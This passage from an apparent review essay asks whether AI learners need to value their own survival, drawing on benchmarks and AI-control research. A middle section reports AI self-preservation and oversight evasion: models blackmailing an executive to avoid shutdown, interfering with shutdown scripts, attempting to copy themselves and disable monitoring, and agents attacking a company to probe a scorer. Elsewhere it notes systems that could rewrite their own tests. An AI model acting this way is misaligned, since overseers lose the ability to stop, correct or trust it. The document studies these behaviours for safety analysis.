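| Darwin Gödel Machine | The programming problems and the archive rules | The agents' programs |
| Eko | The island, the description and the automatic messages | Its activities, notes and programs |
| Value-list agent | The values, their weights and the possible actions | Its plans |

These choices affect what a system learns. If Lehman and Stanley had measured novelty by the speed of the robot's wheels, their search would have collected unusual speeds and might never have left the first corridor. Cloos and colleagues similarly argue that in earlier work, including POET, XLand and curiosity methods, a signal or generator designed by engineers still defines progress.

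Whether such a rule counts as the learner's ultimate value depends on what counts as the learner. Each coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine works on the problem it receives and can't alter the archive rules, which Zhang and colleagues exclude from what they call self-modification. If the learner is a single agent, the rules are part of its makers' purpose rather than a value of its own. If the learner is the whole system, it has a fixed, built-in value, which is a high score on programming problems. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the claim that a learner needs some ultimate value. It is stronger evidence against the claim that a learner needs to value self-persistence, because neither the agent nor the system aims at its own survival.

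The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole lineage is. This measure is closer to evolution's criterion than an agent's own score is, but people chose it too.

A rule can also come from people indirectly. Some task generators ask a language model which new task would be interesting, on the assumption that it has absorbed human judgement from its training text. Molinaro and colleagues note that this assumption had rarely been tested directly, and most of the models in their game chose goals quite differently from people. Eko had no task generator and no score, so this objection is hardest to make there. But Claude Opus 4.7 had already learned from human writing and its developers' training before it reached the island, and that was presumably the source of bowling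 and Orion. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples can't explain everything, since the agents discovered facts about a world that was new to them. That is a good argument that the agents learned on the island, but their disposition to explore may still have come from training.

One way to investigate is to let the system change more of the rules. Zhang and colleagues suggest having the programming problems evolve along with the agents, so that improvement no longer depends on a single fixed objective. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can already edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and that they have made gains in several domains. But such a system still needs a test of whether an edit improved it. If people write that test, the value still comes from outside the system, though less directly. If the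 system can rewrite the test too, it could make the test easier and record progress without learning anything.

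## What language models and their agents show

The curiosity of the agents on Cloos and colleagues' island probably came from the training of their underlying language model. That training includes no reward for survival, yet it has produced the broadest artificial learners so far. If these models can learn in almost any domain, they are a counterexample to the claim that an artificial learner must value self-persistence to keep learning across domains.

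### Breadth without a survival reward

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, the model works through an enormous body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log P(next token | the tokens before it).

Suppose a manual contains the sentence "If the freeze-dryer's pump gets noisy, change the oil." A model that gives "oil" a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 on that word. If it raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. To do that reliably, it has to learn something about pumps, and to lower its loss on text about contract law or chess openings, it has to learn something about those too. In the second stage, developers set the model tasks and reward success, for example when its program passes a test. Neither stage rewards the model for staying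 in existence.

*Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) attributes the models' success mainly to training very large networks on diverse data. In the shared-context argument, an ultimate value makes a wide range of things worth learning. Diverse data does the same for a text predictor, which gains as much from a sentence about pianos as from one about power cuts.

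Mumuni and Mumuni nevertheless called the models' abilities superficial and brittle. They argued that general intelligence needs "embodied sentience", the capacity to feel sensations, partly because it would let an agent align its decisions with a more universal, intrinsic goal. This is close to the claim that a learner needs an ultimate value. The models have since improved a great deal without anyone adding such a capacity.

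IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures on office work for a model released in November. The model answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test on real spreadsheets and reports, and it passed legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Such tasks resemble the models' training material, so the results are better evidence of breadth than of an ability to learn something new.

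### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes much closer to measuring that ability. It consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to act to find out what the controls do, work out the rules and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. ARC Prize (2026) describes the games as rewarding "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear". They rely only on basic notions that people have without special knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

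*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1% on the benchmark when it appeared in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and determines what the model can keep from one move to the next. The standard harness lets every company's model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

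*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, also compares Astra's results in the second harness with those of about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even once they could finish the games.

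ARC Prize's *Results* includes scores up to late November 2026. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are earlier tests in which nothing responds to the player:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
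| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

The list does not give the harness for each score. Its entry for GPT-6 is 99.95%, so the top three scores are probably comparable to Astra's 99.9%, not its 62.7%. Inkling 2 Small does nearly as well as the leaders on the oldest test but fails almost completely at the games. Nobody has suggested that GPT-6.2 has a greater stake in its own survival than Inkling 2 Small does, so the difference presumably comes from the models' size and training, or from the harness.

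These results are strong evidence that a system can learn in an unfamiliar setting without valuing its survival, but much weaker evidence about whether it will *keep* learning. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals. Once a model has solved a game, it has nothing left to find in it, and the experimenter supplies the next one.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who co-wrote *Reward Is Enough*, denies that language models are intelligent in the relevant sense. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that intelligence requires a goal and that predicting the next token isn't one, because the prediction has no effect on the world. If a model predicts "filter" where a manual has "oil", the rest of the manual stays the same. Sutton also objected that the model learns what a person would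 say, not what would happen, so it doesn't learn from the consequences of its own actions.

Sutton holds this view even though supporters of larger models often quote his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, summarises the essay as arguing that computation, rather than knowledge that designers build in by hand, has reliably driven progress. Sutton objects that text from people is also a form of built-in human knowledge, and that learning from experience would scale further.

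The point about prediction is correct for the first stage of training, but it doesn't cover the second, where the model writes programs and its reward depends on whether they work. By the standard of *Reward Is Enough*, earning that reward is a goal. Patel replied similarly after the interview, arguing that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. A network with random weights would almost never produce a working program, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Training it on text prediction first lets it write enough working programs to learn from the reward.

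The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy offered another defence, comparing the first stage to a crude form of evolution. A newborn zebra can run within hours without learning by trial and error, because most of what it needs is in place at birth. Karpathy agreed with Sutton that the resulting model is unlike an animal, though, and thought the two might be different kinds of intelligence.

ARC-AGI-3 partly tests the objection about experience. In one setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze with guards, Astra began with a program for finding its way, added rules for combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what it observed. The maze responded to its actions, and Astra learned to predict what would happen rather than what a person would say. So a current model can learn from its own experience during a task, though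 this doesn't show whether the learning lasts.

Even if Sutton is right that intelligence requires a goal, that goal need not be survival, as *Reward Is Enough* implies. His objection therefore supports the claim that a learner needs some ultimate value, but not that this value must be self-persistence.

### Breadth borrowed from people

A defender of self-persistence can argue that language models benefit from survival values second-hand. People wrote about medicine, farming, law and weather because they needed to stay alive and look after each other, and they chose which facts were worth recording. A model trained on this text learns from what they selected, and it may be able to do without survival values only because the people who wrote the text had them.

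No language model would exist if the people who wrote its training text had not survived. But, as with the rat's curiosity, an origin in survival doesn't make survival the learner's own aim. The claim at issue is about what a learner must value, and the source of its training text isn't one of its values.

People also get most of their knowledge from others, and few people who use a fridge could have invented one. Bakshi cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that accurate social learning distinguishes human intelligence and lets knowledge accumulate over generations. If borrowing knowledge disqualifies language models as general learners, then most of what people learn shouldn't count as general learning either. A defender of the view that learners need an ultimate value can fairly answer that children feel hunger, fear and pain as they learn from others, and a model doesn't.

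A stronger form of the objection is that a model will fail where human writing gives no guidance. The ARC-AGI-3 games test this to some extent, because the player must discover each game's rules. Astra did so well that this prediction now looks weak. It invented a compact notation for tracking the games, in which one short line could record the positions and lengths of several moving parts. But the notation resembled algebra and computer code, which are human inventions, and people designed the games around concepts that people share. A world built on no human concepts would be a harder test, though it isn't clear what such a world would be like.

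An experimenter might try to settle the question by training a model only on text unconnected to survival, but this would be very difficult. The text would have to exclude cooking, medicine, and most of law and history, and even much of mathematics began with measuring land and counting goods. The alternative is a learner that starts without human text, but the learners in POET and XLand each stayed within one family of simulated tasks. So far, every learner as broad as a language model has knowledge that ultimately comes from living things.

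The objection still has some force against a sweeping conclusion, because language models can't show that a world without any survival values could have produced broad learners. Bakshi argues that a theorist who has only human intelligence to study must separate what any general intelligence would need from what people merely happen to have. Survival values count as necessary only if there is an argument that learning fails without them, and their presence in the ancestry of every known broad learner doesn't provide one.

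### Learning that stays out of the weights

A released language model normally has fixed weights. It keeps what it learns during a conversation or game in its context (the text it is currently working with) or in files it can read later. Critics conclude that it doesn't really keep learning. A household robot built this way could spend a morning working out how to use a freeze-dryer and forget by the next day unless it had written something down.

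Notes and preserved reasoning do go a long way. Astra's weights were the same in both ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, but its scores were not:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

At low effort, better memory raised the score more than fivefold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history, while no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. Neither model's values had changed, so at least some failures that look like a lack of motivation to learn are caused by poor memory.

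A robotics test from November 2026 measured how far such learning carries over to new surroundings. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the company Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid. Each model got five practice runs per task, could save instructions for itself, and was then tested in scenes with different room layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 71 out of 100, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages.

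In the household tasks, none of the models got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in the rack across 90 dishwasher trials. They kept having trouble grasping objects. One reason may be that some manual skills are hard to store as written instructions, just as a person can't learn to ride a bicycle from notes. The controls are another likely cause. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts. After engineers improved the software through which it moved the arms, without changing its weights or any values it may have had, it succeeded in all ten.

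A language model can keep learning by changing its weights. Gaven and colleagues' agent in Little-Zoo did this as it practised, and developers routinely train their models further before releasing a new version. It is hard to let one deployed system do this for years, across many domains, without losing old skills or picking up bad habits. The results here for GPT-6 Astra and its successors show models with fixed weights using better records, not a model learning in this way.

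So the objection does limit what we can conclude from language models. They are strong evidence that a system can be broadly competent and learn quickly without valuing its own survival, but much weaker evidence about learning that continues for a lifetime. But what they lack for lifelong learning is a way to store what they learn. A robot that cared only about its own persistence would forget the freeze-dryer just as completely if its weights were fixed and it kept no notes.

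### Self-preserving behaviour that nobody built in

Language models have also behaved as if they valued survival, although no developer set out to give them that value. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews experiments by the AI company Anthropic and two research organisations, Palisade Research and Apollo Research. All three created artificial situations in which a model's task or continued operation conflicted with human control.

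Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in June 2025. Each acted as an assistant with access to a fictional firm's emails. It learned from them that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. The researchers had removed the less harmful ways for the model to achieve its goal. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made this less common but didn't eliminate it. Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in ordinary use.

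Palisade ran a simpler experiment, in which models solved a series of maths problems after a warning that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it wasn't told to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it was explicitly told to. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied. Chin later ranks these two lowest for compliance, which looks like a mistake. In October, Palisade tried a stronger instruction that put shutdown above everything else. Resistance generally fell, but Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time. A later test with a robot also found some resistance.

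In 2024, Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 by giving it a strongly worded goal and letting it find messages about its coming replacement. The model tried to copy itself in about 2% of these tests and to disable its monitoring in about 5%. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable its monitoring in less than 1% of tests.

The simulation in Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami's *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) is closer to the homeostatic worlds of Yoshida and others. They based it on Sugarscape, a classic model of a society in which agents gather food on a grid. Their language-model agents used up energy and died when it ran out. The agents could gather, share, reproduce or attack, and nobody told them to survive. When food was plentiful, they reproduced and shared. Under extreme scarcity, attack rates in the strongest models exceeded 80%. Masumori and Ikegami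 also told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone, and the share that complied fell from 100% to 33%.

### Task, text or survival

At least three explanations fit the general pattern. Staying in operation may be useful for the assigned task, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. The model may be imitating its training text, in which people and fictional machines rarely accept their own destruction quietly. Or training may have left it with some value for its own persistence. The explanations predict different things when an experimenter changes the situation:

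| Change | Survival serves the task | The model imitates text | The model values survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the assigned goal | Much less resistance | Depends on how the scene reads | Little change |
| Say that the model will never run again | No change | More resistance | More resistance |
| Promise a replacement with the same goal | Little resistance | Depends on how the scene reads | Little change |

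Chin favours the first explanation and states flatly that the behaviour doesn't come from survival instincts. Apollo's results fit this explanation well, since the model resisted much less when its goal was weaker. The explanation also fits Palisade's suggestion that training on maths and programming, which rewards the right final answer, may teach a model to get around obstacles. A shutdown would then be one obstacle among many, and the model might try just as hard to get around a missing file.

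Other findings are harder to explain if models resist only to finish their task. The models Palisade tested resisted shutdown more when they were told that they would never run again, which should make no difference to a model whose only goal is to finish today's maths problems. In Anthropic's tests, some models resorted to blackmail even when they were told that their replacement would share their goals. If completing the task were their only goal, that replacement would serve it equally well.

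Imitation can explain both results. In stories, a permanent end is more frightening than a pause, and a character rarely takes comfort in a competent successor. Imitation also fits a study that Anthropic published in May 2026. According to Chin, training Claude on safety principles and on fiction about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and newer Claude models are at or near zero on the original test. If the habit came partly from stories, training on different stories should change it. But the same training could also have changed a real value, so the result doesn't rule out the third explanation.

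Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the situation as real than when it suspected a test. This counts against the idea that it was only play-acting. But a model may also have learned to behave well whenever it suspects a test, which would produce the same difference.

The Sugarscape result is similarly ambiguous. An agent that dies in the poison can't bring back any treasure, so turning back may be the sensible choice whether it ranks survival or the task higher. A cleaner version would let the agent deliver the treasure and then die. Masumori and Ikegami themselves suggest that training on human text leaves models with survival-oriented habits, which is closer to imitation than to an ultimate value.

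Anthropic later found other bad behaviour after the blackmail had declined, such as secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. Chin also thinks the same underlying motive caused this behaviour. That conclusion seems premature, because helping with someone else's fraud does not obviously serve a model's survival or its original goal, and the various faults may have separate causes.

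Some evidence from outside these staged dilemmas comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' messages and reasoning. It reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than survival. Stealing the answers seemed to be their second motive.

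METR inferred the motive from what the agents wrote and did, and written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts. But the finding fits systems that were trained to earn scores. It also shows a large group of agents investigating something persistently and ingeniously for a reason other than staying in existence.

*GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that OpenAI built after the incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. These figures come from the developer and cover one kind of situation. But the test provokes this behaviour by making a task hard to complete, without having to threaten the model's existence, as one would expect from the task explanation.

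## Choosing the ultimate value: effects on adaptation and on human control

If language-model agents misbehave mostly in pursuit of their tasks, leaving out a survival value won't by itself make a learner easy to control. A designer choosing an ultimate value has to consider both whether the learner will keep learning when its world changes and whether people will be able to stop or alter it.

Suppose a family with a household robot moves to a house with steep stairs, a gas cooker and a new baby. A year later, they decide to replace the robot. Its ultimate value affects what it learns in the new house and how it responds to the decision:

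| Ultimate value | Learning in the new house | Response when people want to stop or alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own persistence | Studies the stairs and sockets, but the baby only if the baby affects its survival | Has a reason to resist shutdown, but may accept changes that leave it running |
| Several bounded needs | Relearns whatever upsets a need, then slows down | Depends on whether being off counts as an unmet need |
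| Curiosity or competence | Explores everything, useful or not | Has a reason to resist, because a stopped robot discovers nothing |
| A purpose that people set | Studies what the purpose requires | May resist until it has achieved the purpose, unless the purpose includes letting people stop it |
| No goals of its own | Updates its predictions from the data people supply | Has no reason to resist |

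### Fixed values and the end of learning

He, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework*, describe an agent by its cognitive architecture C, its skills U and its values V. The architecture selects a value to increase, such as health, then chooses skills and sets tasks that serve it. New values create a need for new skills. He and colleagues describe people's values as progressing from food and safety, through reputation and responsibility, to the concerns of a whole society.

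Learning can therefore stop when the values stop growing, which He and colleagues write as V_t → V_∞ as t → ∞. Their example is a monkey that has mastered feeding and survival, sees no value in anything else and stops improving. Monkeys are also physically able to make fire by striking stones together, but they don't learn to because they can't see what a fire would be worth. He and colleagues add that an ordinary reinforcement learner converges if its reward is fixed and its algorithm provably improves that reward.

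The monkey example illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it, and the accompanying mathematics assumes much of what it shows. In one case, C, U and V always move downhill on a fixed landscape, so the system tends to settle at a low point. The paper doesn't derive that landscape from any real learner. It ends by recommending that designers define clear values in advance, because models trained on human text absorb conflicting ones.

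Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, argue that this recommendation would bring on the very halt that He and colleagues describe. In their own argument, a purpose determines which signals count as relevant. Let P(E) be the best performance a learner can reach from a body of relevant experience E. They assume that more experience never lowers P and that P has an upper limit P*. As experience accumulates,

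P(E₁) ≤ P(E₂) ≤ P(E₃) ≤ … ≤ P*,

and a sequence that never falls and can't pass a limit has to level off. Extra computing power doesn't help, because the limit depends on the purpose and the signals it admits. A robot that cares only about a clean kitchen floor might go from 60% clean to 90% and then 97%, after which it has almost nothing left to learn.

This argument works well for a narrow value in a stable world, but it applies only if the tasks and relevant signals stay fixed. If the family moves, the robot's score might drop to 70%, and it would have to start learning again with the same value. With a broad purpose, such as keeping a family well, so much is relevant that the robot might never reach the limit in its working life. Hegelich and colleagues also claim that any growing stream of experience brings the learner close to P* in a finite number of steps, but this doesn't follow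 from their assumptions. For example, a robot that only cleans one corner will level off far below the limit.

Hegelich and colleagues propose a system that constructs new purposes when it has little left to learn from the old ones. Recombining existing purposes isn't enough, because the number of combinations is limited. Three basic purposes joined by "and", "or" and "not", for instance, give at most 256 distinct combinations. Their proposal therefore includes a built-in directive to create new purposes. If the system can revise that directive, it could drop it and stop learning, but otherwise one of its values is fixed after all. Hegelich and colleagues let the first purpose be preserving life, gaining knowledge, promoting human welfare or something else, so even this strong case for a built-in directive doesn't require self-persistence.

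### The danger of drift

A learner that can revise its values can give up a harmful aim, as the creatures in Bailey's simulated ecosystem did, but it can also give up a good one. Minai warns that an agent which learns throughout a long life could lose its "factory settings" for good behaviour, through gradual dilution or by choice. If each revision carried a 1% risk of removing the robot's rule against leaving the gas on, the rule would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 revisions. Minai argues that drift is likely but doesn't measure it, so the real rate could be much higher or lower than 1%.

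Drift can also happen without an accident. A robot that values a tidy kitchen might come to prefer a kitchen that people rarely use, and then one they can't enter. Each change could look like an improvement by the standard the previous change set.

Keeping the values fixed doesn't fully solve this, because a value depends on the concepts that express it. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that an agent's values can't stay fixed while its model of the world is incomplete. For example, a robot with a rule to keep children away from the stairs has to decide whether a teenager or a doll counts as a child. To adjust the values later, people must either give the agent new rewards, which it might learn to manipulate, or revise the values by hand, which is very difficult.

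Potapov and Rodionov suggest teaching values in stages, as parents do. People supply rewards at first, the agent learns which situations those rewards favour, and it then pursues the situations instead of the rewards. They tried this in a small simulated world with a dangerous state that the agent's ordinary reward did not reflect. Early on, the agent also received "social" rewards from outside. After those rewards stopped and the ordinary ones changed, it kept the values it had learned. They consider the approach feasible but say they can't prove it safe.

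A designer could also fix a few prohibitions and leave everything else open to revision. Minai similarly suggests building in features that limit or expose bad behaviour before it becomes dangerous. The fixed part then has to keep its meaning as the robot's understanding grows, which is the difficulty Potapov and Rodionov identified.

### Why a robot might resist shutdown

Suppose the family wants to switch the robot off for good, and the robot can either comply or try to prevent it, perhaps by hiding. Let p be the chance that resistance works and c its cost to the robot. R is the value of the work that would otherwise go undone, L is the number of extra days the robot would run, and w is the value it places on each of those days for its own sake. Compared with complying,

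gain from resisting = p(R + wL) − c.

Take p = 0.5, c = 2 and L = 100:

| What the robot values | Task finished (R = 0) | Task unfinished (R = 10) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only its task (w = 0) | −2 | 3 |
| Its task and its own persistence (w = 1) | 48 | 53 |

A robot that values persistence only as a means has nothing to gain from resisting once the task is finished, so it complies. The robot that values persistence for its own sake resists in both cases, and with these numbers it does so for any w above 0.04. The designer could penalise resistance, but to deter the second robot the penalty would have to exceed 50 when it has 100 days to gain, and 500 when it has 1,000.

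R is also zero if a replacement will do the unfinished work equally well, so only the second robot still has a reason to resist.

The comparison is less reassuring for a goal that takes years. A robot that has to provide dinners for a decade has unfinished work on almost every day of that decade. Long, varied goals also give a learner the most reason to keep learning, so a designer who picks such a goal to avoid building in self-persistence may still get a robot that resists shutdown. If resisting has no downside, a robot that has finished its task is only indifferent between resisting and stopping, which is weaker than being willing to stop.

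A robot that values only its own persistence can be easier to alter than one that values only good dinners, even though it is harder to stop. Suppose engineers plan to retrain the robot as a gardener. Retraining threatens everything it cares about if it values only good dinners, but it has no reason to object if it values only its own persistence and counts the retrained machine as itself.

### Bounded needs and unlimited goals

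The AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas has argued for giving machines several bounded goals, modelled on homeostasis, instead of one quantity to maximise. Suppose a robot stocks a larder. If its score is the number of meals in stock, n, every extra meal adds a point, so the robot has a reason to keep adding meals without limit. If its score is −(n − 10)², going from two meals to three adds 15 points, going from nine to ten adds 1, and going from ten to eleven subtracts 1. If the robot has several such goals, it gains most by working on whichever is furthest from its target.

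Curiosity usually has no such limit, because there is always more to discover. Potapov and Rodionov warn that even this seemingly safe value gives a machine reason to acquire more computing resources and protect its source of reward.

Bounds on a quantity don't limit how long the robot has an incentive to maintain it. If the larder robot earns one point for each day the stock is within bounds, 100 more days are worth 100 points, so it has the same incentive to resist shutdown as the robot that values running for its own sake. The designer would also have to limit the task's duration, for example by ending it on Sunday, or make the robot treat being off as no worse than having its needs met.

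A target can also encourage excessive checking. A robot trying to make certain it has exactly ten meals could count them all night, or lock the larder so that nobody changes the number. It helps to allow a tolerance, such as accepting eight to twelve meals on a single count, but the robot must still follow the bounded goal. Pihlakas and colleagues tested language models on simple long-running tasks with targets like these, and found that some managed well at first and then began to increase one quantity without limit.

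The move to a new house would leave several of these needs unmet at once, so the robot would start learning again, but only until it had met them.

### A purpose set by people

A curious robot in the new house might spend its first week examining door hinges. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, are concerned that a robot driven only by intrinsic motivation will waste time on things its users don't need, or search a visitor's bag and break fragile objects. They propose a framework with three levels:

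1. A *purpose* is what the designer or user wants, such as having fruit sorted into containers.
2. A *desire* is the robot's internal version of that purpose, in a form that applies anywhere.
3. A *goal* is a particular state that satisfies the desire in one setting, such as bananas in the basket and pineapples in the case.

Designers build in some desires, which Baldassarre and colleagues call needs, such as keeping the battery sufficiently charged. The robot acquires other desires, called missions, from its users. When the family moves, the mission of sorting fruit stays the same, but the robot has to find new goals because the fruit and the containers are different. The robot can therefore adapt without changing its mission, and users can replace the mission when their wishes change.

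Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested part of this idea with a simulated robot arm on a table that also held two boxes and a red, a green and a blue cube. A user gave a spoken purpose, such as "learn to manipulate blue objects". A language model then chose the relevant objects from those the camera had detected, and the arm began practising near one of them.

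The arm's reward had three equally weighted parts. One was for novelty, which the system measured by how much several predictors disagreed about what would happen next. The second was for bringing the gripper within 15 cm of a relevant object, and the third for lifting that object at least 5 cm. The arm did not know which tasks would come later. The researchers tested it on 24 goals, each presented as an image:

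| Type of goal | Number |
|---|---:|
| Hold a particular posture | 6 |
| Reach the green or blue cube | 2 |
| Push the green or blue cube to a target | 8 |
| Put the green or blue cube in the correct box | 8 |

Cartoni and colleagues compared their system with LEXA, the curiosity-driven learner they had built it on, and with their own version of a successor called ALAN. The purpose-directed arm did significantly better than both on goals that involved the cube that was part of its purpose. It learned to put that cube in a box, which the other two had not begun to learn. It did somewhat worse on goals that involved the other cube, and about the same on postures.

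The experiment was small, with three training runs per condition and nine for LEXA. Part of the gain probably came from the extra rewards, since lifting a cube is most of the task of putting it in a box. But the arm also got better at pushing, which earned no reward of its own. So a purpose set from outside can direct open-ended learning without placing any value on the robot's survival, though with some loss of breadth. The arm's surroundings and purpose stayed the same during each run, and nobody tried to stop it, so the experiment provides no evidence about adapting to a changing world or about human control.

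The most serious objection is that the robot may form the wrong desire. Baldassarre and colleagues call this the purpose-desire alignment problem and leave it unsolved. A robot told to sort fruit might learn to want containers that *look* full, and pursue that aim just as reliably in every house. It would also have a reason to prevent a shutdown that would leave the fruit unsorted.

"The Off-Switch Game" (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows that a robot that is unsure what its users want has a reason to let them intervene. Suppose the robot is considering throwing out a family's old papers, and thinks it equally likely that this is worth 10 points to the family or −10. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. If the robot proposes the plan first and the family stops it whenever the plan is bad, the average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot loses this reason to let the family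 intervene if it becomes certain about what they want, even if it is wrong.

### Bounded alignment

Minai doubts that anyone could fully control a generally intelligent agent, whatever its purpose. A useful robot needs autonomy, creativity and motivation of its own, but these qualities also enable it to deceive and disobey. Minai argues that a designer has to give up some obedience, honesty and transparency to get enough of them. The realistic aim is *bounded alignment*, in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, though not necessarily ideal. People expect no more than this of one another or of a trained dog.

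To achieve it, Minai would make agents more like animals, so that people and agents can understand each other, and would teach them ethics from the start. Developers now usually train a capable model first and correct its behaviour afterwards, which Minai compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. Minai would instead teach an agent simple rules while its abilities were simple, as owners house-train a puppy, and harder rules as it developed.

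Many agents that behave acceptably "almost always" can still produce a lot of bad behaviour. If a million robots each made 1,000 decisions a day and 99.99% of those decisions were acceptable, 100,000 a day would still be unacceptable. Most would be trivial, but a few might not be. The comparison with people and dogs also weakens where control matters most, because Minai expects that artificial agents could copy their minds and out-think their owners, which a badly behaved dog can't do.

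Minai also calls kill switches "counterproductive and futile" for agents that are loose in the world. That may be true of a program that can copy itself across the internet, but is much less convincing for a household robot whose owners can remove its battery. o3 interfered far less often when Palisade told it to allow shutdown, which suggests that simple measures can help a lot even with software, though they don't give complete control.

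### Whether mortal machines would care

Christov-Moore and colleagues think that vulnerability could make agents safer. Many of a mortal agent's future options depend on others. The household robot needs someone to repair its grippers, so keeping that person well also protects the robot. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that if the robot came to include such a partner in the self it protects, it could care for that person as it cares for its own body. They also expect that an agent will avoid drastic, irreversible gambles once it has learned how hard some losses are to undo.

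They cite two simulations. In one, an agent that maximised the variety of its future actions and states gave up some of its own freedom so that a pet could move about more. It did so when the pet's states were part of what the agent represented. In the other, two agents both had to keep their bodies in balance to survive. An agent that could merely observe its partner's condition did not help. Help appeared only when the partner's condition entered the agent's own drive:

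total drive = own deviation + k × partner's deviation.

Suppose fetching a blanket for the baby increases the robot's own deviation by 1 and reduces the baby's by 4. With k = 0, the total rises by 1 and the robot stays where it is. With k = 0.5, the total falls by 1 and the robot fetches the blanket.

The second result counts against the stronger part of the proposal. The agents were already mortal and could see their partners' needs, but they didn't care for their partners until someone built care into their drive. A designer might be able to build the same care into a robot that places no value on its own survival. Care that rests on mutual dependence is also conditional, because a robot that cares for a family in return for help surviving would lose that reason once the family ordered a replacement.

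Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents might accept correction because they share people's priorities. But for a mortal agent, nothing is more irreversible than permanent shutdown, so the caution that would keep it from taking drastic risks would also give it a reason to avoid being shut down.

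### Systems without goals of their own

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prefer not to give a powerful system any goals. They argue that almost any goal, however harmless it sounds, can lead a capable agent to seek self-preservation and power as a means to it. Their proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. In the shutdown formula, R and w would both be zero because the system wouldn't prefer one future to another.

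Several features of the design are meant to stop goals from forming. Training would not depend on the real-world effects of the system's answers. For some questions, the system would predict what would happen if it didn't exist, so that it couldn't make a forecast come true by announcing it. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make the system safer as well as more accurate, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it.

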